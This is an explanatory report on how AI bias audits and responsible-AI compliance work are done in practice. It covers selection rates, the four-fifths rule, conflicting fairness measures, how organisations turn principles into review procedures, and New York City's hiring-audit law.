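# Ethical judgement as a job requirement: how AI bias audits and compliance duties are carried out in practice

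## What an AI bias audit is and how it measures bias

An AI bias audit is a documented test of whether an AI system's results or errors differ between groups of people. For example, an employer that screens job applications with software may want to know whether it passes women less often than men. An auditor counts how many men and women applied and how many of each the software moved forward, then judges whether the gap between the two pass rates is large enough to matter. Auditors run similar tests on software that scores borrowers, picks out welfare applications for investigation or rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

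Sex, race, age and disability are protected characteristics, meaning traits on which the law forbids discrimination. Some organisations test for bias because they want to know how their product behaves. Others have a compliance duty, meaning that a law, rule, contract or settlement requires them to do something and to be able to prove they did it. New York City's hiring law, in effect since July 2023, imposes such a duty on employers who use certain automated tools. An employer who tests carefully but keeps no record has still not met the duty.

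An AI bias audit often requires only a few divisions. The harder work is deciding beforehand which tool to examine, whose data to use, which groups to consider, and what kind of inequality to look for. Laws and company principles settle some of these questions, but the person doing the audit has to decide the rest, so the job requires ethical judgement.

### Who carries out the audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system against stated expectations, made so that someone can hold the system's owner to account. Auditors must be operationally separate from the engineers who built the system, but they can work for the same company if the separation is real. A developer's check of her own model before release is useful testing, but it is not an audit under this definition.

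*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) sorts auditors by their relation to the company being audited: its own staff, contractors it pays, and outsiders with no contract. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "external" only if there is no contract, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the word for an independent party that the company hires. Readers told that a tool has passed an "external audit" therefore still need to check who paid for it.

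A company's own staff have the best access to the system and the best chance of getting a fault fixed, but companies seldom publish what their staff find. In one well-known exception, news came out in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

Hired auditors use very different methods. The researchers Wilson and Mislove audited pymetrics, which sells candidate screening, by examining its code and testing it on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells a similar service, by reading documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the firm. Both companies drew criticism for how they used the results. Pymetrics marketed the study as a "third-party audit", although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Critics said that HireVue misrepresented ORCAA's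 findings and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

Researchers and journalists who work without the company's consent can publish what they like, and they have done the most to make the public aware of the problem. But Birhane and colleagues note that these auditors struggle to obtain the information they need and risk retaliation afterwards. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least "black-box" access, the ability to submit inputs they choose and observe the outputs. This access exposes no trade secrets and works even before a system goes into use, but it doesn't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

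### Scope, data and groups

A bias audit usually runs through seven stages: scope, data, choice of groups, choice of measure, calculation, report and repair.

Setting the scope of an audit means deciding what to examine. A hiring process may contain a résumé filter, an online test, a ranking and two interviews, and women may do badly at one stage and well at the next. US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to explain how they would judge hiring tests. The Guidelines, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), the federal agency for job discrimination, start with the "bottom line" of the whole process. If the process as a whole shows no adverse impact (a substantially lower success rate for one group), the agencies will not usually expect the employer to test each component. An auditor who adopts that scope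 can leave a filter with adverse impact unexamined because a later interview offsets it. An auditor who examines only the filter cannot tell whether the whole process has adverse impact, because the other stages also affect who gets the job.

Records of real applicants show how the tool affected them, but a new tool has no such records, and many applicants decline to state their sex or race. The guidelines allow an employer with many applicants to keep records on a sample, provided the sample is large enough and resembles the applicant pool. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar use elsewhere. If an employer fails to keep data and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

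The auditor then chooses which groups to compare. The guidelines call for records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups. They do not cover the separate laws on age and disability, so an audit based on them does not show whether a tool is biased against applicants over fifty. A tool may also treat women and Black applicants reasonably well overall but still treat Black women badly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Kearns and colleagues that auditing a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others. But dividing applicants into more subgroups leaves fewer people in each, which causes problems at the next stage.

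### Selection rates and the role of chance

Suppose 40 men and 20 women apply, and the tool moves 12 of the men and 4 of the women forward. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects or moves forward, so it is 30% for men and 20% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women that is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67.

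The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and this tool's ratio is below 0.8. The rule comes from the 1978 guidelines, where it helped the agencies decide which employers to examine more closely. An employer whose test showed no adverse impact did not have to produce a validity study, which is research showing that the test relates to job performance. Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that it was never a rule of law and that courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive. Software vendors and auditors nonetheless often use it as a measure of legal compliance. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including this rule, according to *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*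 on the HR news site TrustList.

The ratio is unreliable with so few people. If one more woman had advanced, the women's rate would have been 25% and the ratio 0.83, and the tool would have passed. A significance test addresses this by estimating how often a gap at least this large would occur by chance if the tool were equally likely to advance anyone. In the common version, the z-test, the auditor divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Here 16 of 60 applicants advanced overall, or about 27%, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The observed difference is 10 points, so z is about 0.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. By convention, statisticians start to doubt that chance explains a gap when z passes roughly 2.

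If all the numbers were ten times larger, with 120 of 400 men and 40 of 200 women selected, the ratio would still be 0.67. But z would be about 2.6, and luck would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. The impact ratio measures only the size of the gap, so an auditor who reports 0.67 without the head counts leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

With a very large pool of applicants, significance tests will pick up differences too small to matter, and with a small pool they can miss serious discrimination. Courts therefore consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, without a fixed formula, and the guidelines also make allowances in both directions.

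The ratio also gives odd results when an employer is very selective. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. It is hard to believe that the first process, which fails the four-fifths rule with a difference of half a percentage point, is always worse than the second, which passes with a difference of 17 points.

Many tools produce a score and leave the employer to set a cutoff. When men's and women's scores are distributed differently, the impact ratio changes with the cutoff. An employer could pick a cutoff at which both groups pass at equal rates even though the ranking strongly favours men. If recruiters then work down the list from the top, the women who passed may never get a call.

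### Errors, and why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates don't measure whether the tool was right. An auditor who knows, or can estimate, which applicants could do the job can instead compare the tool's errors across groups, using four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who can do the job. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those capable people whom the tool advances, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the others whom it advances. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the people the tool advances who can do the job.

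These quantities are not independent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects them, here with TPR in place of her equivalent term:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate (FPR) equals the ratio of people in the group who can do the job to those who cannot, times the ratio of wrong to right selections, (1 − PPV)/PPV, times the true positive rate (TPR). Multiplying the number of people who can do the job by the TPR gives the number of right selections, and multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong selections by the number of people who cannot do the job gives the FPR.

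Suppose a tool's PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in each of two groups of 100 applicants. Half the applicants in group A can do the job, and a fifth of those in group B can.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 50 | 20 |
| Can do the job and advance | 30 | 12 |
| Cannot do the job and advance | 20 | 8 |
| PPV | 30/50 = 0.6 | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| TPR | 30/50 = 0.6 | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| FPR | 20/50 = 0.4 | 8/80 = 0.1 |
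| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A capable applicant is equally likely to advance in either group, and a recommendation from the tool is equally reliable for both. Yet an applicant who cannot do the job is four times as likely to advance in group A, and the impact ratio for group B is 0.4, far below four-fifths. Correcting either disparity would make recommendations for group B less reliable. To raise group B's false positive rate to 0.4 with the same TPR, the tool would have to advance 32 people who cannot do the job as well as the 12 who can, and the PPV for group B would drop to 0.27. To equalise selection rates, it would have to advance 50 people from a group in which only 20 are capable, so the PPV could not exceed 0.4.

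The best-known dispute over this concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both sides' figures were correct. With base rates that far apart, any cutoff that gave equal positive predictive values (PPVs) had to give unequal error rates.

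Other pairs of measures conflict too. Researchers usually group fairness measures into three families: equal selection rates (demographic parity), equal error rates (equalized odds), and scores that mean the same thing for every group (calibration, which is closely related to equal PPV). According to *The Pokémon Theorem*, Barocas and colleagues showed that every pair of the three conflicts when base rates differ. The exceptions are of little practical use. A tool that never made mistakes could have equal error rates and equal PPVs, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that equal selection rates and equal error rates are compatible only if base rates match or the tool decides at random.

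Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters, and the choice depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates (equal shares of true cases missed) for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, where a false positive means locking up a person who would have done nothing. For a doctor who reads every patient's score against one threshold, calibration comes first. These are sensible starting points, but fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and other people could defend different choices.

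Error rates also have critics. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a group's false positive rate can fall because predictions for that group got worse. The rate also falls, without helping anyone in detention, if more people who will not reoffend enter the pool of defendants, because the number wrongly detained stays the same while the number it is divided by grows.

Hiring audits mostly use selection rates because an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and so can't calculate the true error rates. The drawback is that a tool that picks at random from both groups will score very well.

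### Report and repair

What an auditor reports depends partly on whether the audience is the client's lawyers, its engineers, a regulator or the public. A single figure is the easiest result to publish, but readers are also most likely to misread it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting only one measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see.

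Raghavan and Kim describe how developers of hiring software often change a tool when its results are bad. The developers build a model, compare selection rates across groups, remove the pieces of data that contribute most to any significant gap, and rebuild, repeating this until the model passes. They may be trying to avoid discrimination or to pass the test the company expects a court to use, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. The worry is that developers stop asking why the gap arose.

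A system can also pass a bias audit only because of how the audit measures bias. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the traditional measures, but a gap of about 10% remained when measured with data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group. Birhane and colleagues, who reviewed 341 academic audit studies alongside the work of law firms, journalists and consultancies, found that only some audits lead to a change in the product or any other consequence for its owner.

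### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, and reducing one can create the other. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, covers both, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, and it can be unlawful without any intent if the employer cannot justify the practice. A screening tool can have a disparate impact on women even if it has no data on applicants' sex. But many of the techniques computer scientists have devised for reducing disparate impact use each person's sex or race as an input, and Raghavan and Kim report that developers of hiring tools mostly avoid these techniques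 for fear that using them would itself count as discrimination.

A disparate impact claim proceeds in three steps. First, the person suing must show a disparity, usually with the kind of statistics described above. For the tool that advanced 120 of 400 men and 40 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.67 and a z of 2.6 would be a reasonable start, but the same ratio from 60 applicants probably would not. Showing a disparity does not establish discrimination, but it does require the employer to justify its selection method.

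The employer can then defend the practice as "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", typically with evidence that the tool's scores predict job performance. That evidence has to fit how the employer uses the tool. Under the EEOC guidelines, a study that supports using a score as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking applicants by it.

An employer that has justified a practice can still lose at the last step if the person suing identifies a less discriminatory alternative and the employer refuses to adopt it. Such an alternative is another model or practice that serves the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. Very few cases succeed this way, according to Raghavan and Kim. Under the guidelines, employers should still look for alternatives whenever they carry out a validity study, and where two procedures are "substantially equally valid", they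 should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. This is a demanding standard for machine learning because a developer can generate hundreds of slightly different models in an afternoon. Someone has to decide how many to try and how much less accurate a model can be and still count as equally good.

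## What employers ask of the staff, and how written principles become procedures

People who check AI systems for bias work under many job titles. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people in seven countries who audit AI systems against ethical or legal standards. Their titles included president, product manager, director of analytics, researcher and chief compliance officer. Some audited their own employers in finance, insurance, retail and telecommunications, but most came from outside firms such as consultancies, law firms and software start-ups. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, spoke to 35 audit practitioners, including statisticians, data journalists and government advisers.

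Some companies also employ responsible AI staff, whose job includes reviewing the company's own AI systems for fairness, safety and ethics. They depend heavily on colleagues. To review a hiring tool, they may need a data scientist to calculate selection rates, a lawyer to explain what the law requires, a compliance officer to keep the evidence, and a product manager willing to delay the release until the results are in. These people often misunderstand one another. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that data scientists "don't necessarily want to hear opinions of other teams", and that she succeeded on one project by forcing them to explain themselves to the compliance and management teams.

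### Job adverts and qualifications

Employers who advertise AI jobs seldom mention this work. Analysts at Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched AI job adverts for phrases such as "responsible AI" and "ethical AI". The share containing them rose from almost zero in 2019 to almost 1% by 2025. The recruitment news site Onrec reports national shares of 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in the United Kingdom, 1.16% in Canada and 1% in the United States, which accounts for nearly half of all AI adverts.

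Searching job adverts for phrases such as "responsible AI" can miss much of this work. A bank that wants someone to test its lending models may advertise for a compliance officer without using the phrase, while another company may use it only to describe itself. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era* (2026), an analysis of 1,143 US privacy job adverts from LinkedIn and Indeed, finds that organisations often add AI governance to existing privacy roles, so someone who applies to protect personal data may also be accountable for how the company's AI treats people. These adverts combine accountability for AI with risk management, compliance, and coordination between legal and technical teams, and they list interpersonal and organisational skills as well as technical ones.

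Adverts for the engineers who build the systems put less weight on ethics. *Understanding the Skills Gap between Higher Education and Industry in the UK* (2024) identified 35 skills in 12 categories in the UK AI sector, and found that ethics made up only a small part of what employers required. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the subject, draws on more than four million AI job adverts, but its data end in 2023, before the EU AI Act became law.

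It is unclear how much the law drives this hiring. Onrec's summary of the Indeed figures attributes the growth more to company strategy and reputation than to regulation, but most of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed put regulation first and reputation second. Both could be right, since a company that pays for an audit probably expects a regulator to ask for one, while a phrase in a job advert costs nothing and makes a good impression on applicants and customers.

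Several bodies now offer qualifications in AI governance and auditing. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, certifies "AI governance professionals". Its exam covers how AI systems work, which laws and standards apply to them, and how an organisation should govern their development and use. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers an advanced certificate in AI audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Its exam covers AI governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit techniques. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, trains and examines auditors in applying them.

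An exam can test whether a candidate knows how to calculate an impact ratio, but it is much harder to test whether she would recognise that a client has chosen the wrong groups to compare, or would say so. The qualifications also do not rest on an agreed method. Schiff and colleagues found no accredited procedure for AI ethics audits in 2022, and Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62% used existing software tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

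### Whether reading a code of ethics changes decisions

The easiest way for an employer to convey its principles is to write them down and ask staff to read them. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether this affects developers' decisions. The ACM, a professional association for computing, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

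The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. One randomly chosen group (29 students and 49 professionals) learned that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others (34 students and 56 professionals) learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

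Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and chose between two actions, or answered "unsure". The researchers took most of the scenarios from dilemmas that developers had posted on an online forum and from an earlier study of business students. Two resembled well-known scandals. In one, based on Volkswagen's, the developer had to decide whether to write software that would cheat a regulator's test.

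The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. With about fifty people in each group, answers to a question had to differ by roughly 19 percentage points to be significant on a simple test, and by more after McNamara and colleagues corrected for testing every scenario separately. The widest gap among professionals was 21 points, on a question about intellectual property, where 35 of 49 chose the same option with the code and 28 of 56 without it. This difference was not significant after the correction. The comparison group had also received a vague ethical message, so the study measured what the code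 added to a general appeal to good standards. It also recorded what people said they would do in a questionnaire with two options, whereas a real developer could also ask a colleague or object to a manager. In earlier studies of other professions, several found that people made fewer unethical decisions with a code in front of them, and others found no effect.

A side result may be more useful to employers. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from seeing how their own choices resemble notorious cases. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already be more careful.

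### Which checks have become routine

Many companies now go beyond a written code. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that fairness testing, documentation and the design of models whose results people can understand, in particular, had changed from personal initiatives into regular work.

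In the earlier studies, many developers had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were usually acting on their own initiative or responding to a public scandal. Some discovered a bias by accident, and others began an assessment after a casual conversation at work. From about 2023, studies describe in-house procedures and dedicated software for testing. Some teams now ask which groups a product might harm while they are still deciding what to build. Developers once chose whether to document their data and models, but some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

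Most of this evidence comes from what staff told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Only two ran controlled experiments, and the ACM study is older than any paper in the review. The literature therefore describes what staff do much better than it establishes whether their work makes AI systems fairer.

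The upward trend could partly reflect who agreed to talk, since researchers mostly interviewed different people in different years. In one exception, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Only nine of the reviewed studies included participants from Asia, and few dealt specifically with generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, whose fairness toolkit is among the tools it discusses.

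More than 120 of the papers in the review found that even staff with responsible AI duties often had too little expertise or training. More than 120 reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 described guidelines and tools as too abstract for real projects. A few studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Even there, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supported it properly or assigned people who knew how to do it.

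### From a principle to a sign-off

Suppose a company that sells résumé-screening software publishes the principle "our systems are fair". Before staff can act on it, the company needs a policy that specifies which products must be reviewed, when and by whom. Deng and colleagues report that companies increasingly have such policies, and that some have turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Many borrow from guidelines published by large technology companies. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, Bughin found that organisations struggled to apply these guidelines, largely because they did not correspond to specific stages of building an AI system. A team told to "ensure fairness" still doesn't know whether to act when it collects the data, when it trains the model or in the week before launch.

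Employers usually turn the policy into a review form. An employee of a Spanish company told Schiff and colleagues that every product is assessed before it reaches the market, using 14 questions tied to the company's five principles. Other auditors listed risks in questionnaires or scorecards and had to record why they rated each one high or low.

Much of the judgement is exercised at this step. The manager of the résumé tool might write that it could disadvantage women, then rate the risk as low because a recruiter reads every recommendation. A reviewer has to decide whether to believe that. If recruiters have two hundred applications and open only the ones at the top of the list, they are a poor safeguard and the rating is too low. The form doesn't show this, so the reviewer has to ask how recruiters use the tool. Auditors in the study were much better at identifying risks than at measuring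 them, and did still less to reduce them.

A checklist then turns the risk into tasks, such as "compare selection rates for men and women". Early research found that teams rarely used fairness checklists. By 2024, Madaio and colleagues had observed data scientists and product managers rewriting the items to suit their own product and building them into tools they already used. This takes skill, because an item written for a lending model may refer to repayment, which has no obvious equivalent in hiring. Staff in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that, without enough time, they would merely tick boxes.

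Data scientists can run the test with free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, which calculate many fairness measures at once. Choosing a measure and interpreting the result are harder than the calculation. Interviewers have repeatedly met practitioners who wanted to use these toolkits but did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates). In a 2022 study, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the sex column from the data. A model can often infer sex from other details, such as a women's college on a résumé, and without the column the team can no longer compare selection rates for men and women.

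Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they had picked. Since the measures often conflict, a developer who tries enough of them has a good chance of finding one that the model passes. A reviewer can guard against this by asking the team to choose its measure and write down the reason before it sees any results.

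Even experienced auditors have few settled standards to rely on. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 11 practitioners about fairness in recommender systems at large technology companies, describe measures and best practices that keep changing. An auditor in Schiff and colleagues' study found that she could not simply reuse the previous year's metrics when she returned to a system. Another had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each model fair or unfair, but gave up that plan after reading more about fairness.

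The last step is the sign-off. Suppose the résumé tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, and the data scientist has a second version with a ratio of 0.85 that predicts job performance slightly less well. Someone has to choose which version to launch. In the audits that Schiff and colleagues studied, auditors sometimes built improved models themselves but left the choice of model and threshold to the client. This is reasonable in that the client is answerable for the product, but it also lets a company commission an audit, learn of a fairer model and launch the other one. The public will usually never know, because the auditors wrote almost all their reports for internal readers.

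Companies often leave it unclear who should sign off. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* reports that many companies publish principles but few define who is responsible for applying them day to day. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers had made AI part of their core business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and six reported a lack of systematic bias testing. Two spoke of financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. Few of the 15 checked AI as their main job, so the findings mostly reflect the impressions of people in IT, data analysis and other departments. Still, if those people cannot tell who is responsible, they will not know whom to warn when they notice a problem.

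### What the audits leave out

A company's principles usually cover more than bias. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, for example, list seven principles, including human oversight, accountability, and social and environmental well-being. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its result) and largely neglected other principles.

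One reason is that clients look to regulation when they decide what to pay for. Another is that auditors can test these three with software, and some of the firms in the study sold tools for this. Other principles require different evidence. For example, an auditor checking whether applicants can get a mistaken rejection corrected would have to follow some complaints through the company and talk to the people who made them. The auditors mostly talked to technical, risk and business staff, and rarely to members of the public or vulnerable groups.

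Ojewale and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they catalogued 390 audit tools. Many of the tools helped auditors evaluate systems or manage standards, but only 45 helped them discover harms. Tools for communicating results or pressing for changes were also much less common. An auditor with these tools can measure a known problem precisely but may never learn of one that nobody has reported.

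Schiff and colleagues also asked auditors how they judged whether an audit had succeeded. Many had no specific measure, and some had never considered the question. Others pointed to a completed report, changes in how the client worked, or a lower disparate impact. One was satisfied to tell a client that his team had dropped 20 features (pieces of input data) from a model, adjusted its settings and greatly reduced its disparate impact. The applicants may well have benefited, but an auditor who has rebuilt a model is no longer separate from the people who made it, so someone else should do the next audit. Many interviewees doubted that their work counted as "true" auditing, and external auditors often hoped that the same client would hire them again.

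These interviews took place from April to August 2022, before New York City's hiring law took effect. Only 34 of the 100 people the researchers approached took part. Auditors who now work to a legal specification have less freedom to choose the scope and measure of an audit, but the study remains a good guide to what happens when the client and auditor decide these themselves.

### Whether principles and practice are separate

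Researchers often call the difficulties in this process a "principles-to-practices gap". Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) use the phrase to describe the position of AI ethics staff who have few industry standards and little clarity about how to apply ideas such as fairness to a particular product. They argue that the gap is hard to close partly because the concepts and technical standards are themselves in dispute. Jonathan Hankins, in a review for the Bassetti Foundation, explains that an abstract principle does not directly specify how to take it into account. On this view, companies need better intermediate steps, and researchers have responded with many toolkits, checklists and frameworks.

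Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object that the problem persists even though the supply keeps growing. They blame the metaphor of a gap to be bridged, which suggests that principles and practices are separate, that work proceeds only from principles to practices, and that neither changes in the meantime. They did fieldwork in three start-ups that had AI in their portfolios and were revising both their principles and their practices. There, principles and practices were intertwined, the work did not run in a straight line, and the organisations' values changed with time and circumstances. Ruster's doctoral thesis, *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, suggests a hive or a jazz duet as a better comparison.

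In the résumé tool example, the company probably hadn't considered whether "our systems are fair" meant equal selection rates or equal error rates when it wrote the principle. The question came up only when a data scientist tested the tool and found that the two conflicted. Managers who believe in a gap may tell her to consult the principle more carefully, but that won't help because the principle doesn't specify which kind of equality to use. On Ruster and Davis's account, the company should treat her result as a reason to rewrite the principle, so that the next team knows which kind it chose and why.

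Three start-ups that were already committed to this work are a narrow basis for a general claim. In a small firm, the founder who writes the principles may sit next to the developer who applies them, while in a large firm a policy team may write them and send a checklist to engineers it has never met. Deng and colleagues describe many product managers and compliance staff who felt unprepared to turn governance goals into tasks engineers could carry out, so "gap" is a fair description for those engineers.

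Ruster and Davis's account applies more easily to voluntary principles than to compliance duties, because a company that gets an awkward test result can revise its own values but not a statute. Laws still leave much open to interpretation, however. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors often had to decide which rules applied and turn vague requirements into specific tests, so in practice they helped determine what the rules meant.

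### Deadlines and the authority to stop a launch

Better principles and tools do not help staff who have no time to use them. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI staff had to fit their checks into schedules and budgets that product teams had set. Participants in two recent studies said unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial bias tests when they could have done deeper ones. Thirteen of the 15 professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. The nine practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) similarly described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection.

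For the résumé tool, a superficial test might only compare men with women. A deeper one would also compare women of different ethnic groups, try several cutoffs and find out how recruiters use the ranking. A team that tests the week before launch has time only for the superficial test, and no time to fix any problems it finds. Starting early therefore matters as much as having plenty of hours for the work.

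Staffing makes the problem worse because companies often assign engineers to the main product first, which leaves few people with the technical skill to test it for fairness. Responsible AI staff then take on work outside their roles, and the studies link this with stress and burnout. Some of their colleagues avoid the field and choose projects with better resources. Start-ups struggle most because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team.

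Staff may also lack the authority to act on their judgement. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists the "power to act" among four common barriers to this work. A reviewer may be able to write "not ready" on a form but not to prevent the launch. Practitioners told researchers that leadership often resisted their advice when it would cost money or delay a release. An outside auditor has even less power, since she can report a problem but cannot make the client fix it.

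Some companies have set up review boards, steering committees or AI councils. Hadley and colleagues proposed "algorithm review boards", modelled on the committees that approve medical and social research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues report that such boards remain relatively rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a fixed place in product development. If a board had that authority and a fixed place, every high-risk product would need its approval before release. Without that power, a board can only advise the product's managers, who decide whether to follow the advice.

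Support from senior leaders can make up for some of this. An internal auditor in Canada told Schiff and colleagues that the work depended on "one or two senior leaders who believe in the importance of this". This support is fragile because those leaders may leave or change their minds. Some researchers also want staff to be able to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, but nobody has settled how non-profit organisations or journalists could support this.

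Staff who cannot stop a launch have to persuade someone who can. According to Deng and colleagues, they argue that responsible AI protects the company's reputation, that customers are asking for it, or that the law requires it or soon will. The legal argument works particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments, which already have managers' attention and a budget. One auditor in Schiff and colleagues' study blamed the lack of money for AI ethics on the lack of well-defined regulation.

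Regulation can also encourage companies to adopt procedures that change little in practice. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI work to that of human resources departments, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied as they became more professional in response to US anti-discrimination law. She found that companies could adopt compliance procedures without changing how they treated people. Legal scholars have added that courts may accept such procedures as evidence of diligence, which gives companies a reason to invest in the paperwork. Deng and colleagues see signs of the same pattern in responsible AI. They recommend that regulators ask companies to justify the trade-offs they made and show what they did about each risk they found, because a company cannot do this just by completing a form.

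## New York City's hiring law: how an auditor carries out the audit

New York City was the first place to require companies to have their hiring software audited for bias. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use software whose score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion, which the law calls an automated employment decision tool. The employer has to work out whether the law covers its software, hire an independent auditor and obtain the data. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. The employer then publishes a summary, gives candidates ten business days' notice and has the audit repeated every year.

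The Council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces the law. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists the groups to compare and gives the formulas, but sets no pass mark. In one of its worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The rule attaches no consequence to that result, and the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and applicants keep their right to sue.

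### Deciding whether the law covers a tool

Under the rule, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose a recruiter combines a software score with an interview and a written test. The law covers the software if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if the score and the interview count for 40% each. Where recruiters don't use fixed percentages, whoever decides whether the law applies has to find out how they use the score.

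The law covers screening at any stage of hiring, but it doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite, because they haven't applied yet. For the law to apply, the job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. A computer must also have set at least some of the inputs or their weights, so a formula whose weights a manager set by hand is exempt.

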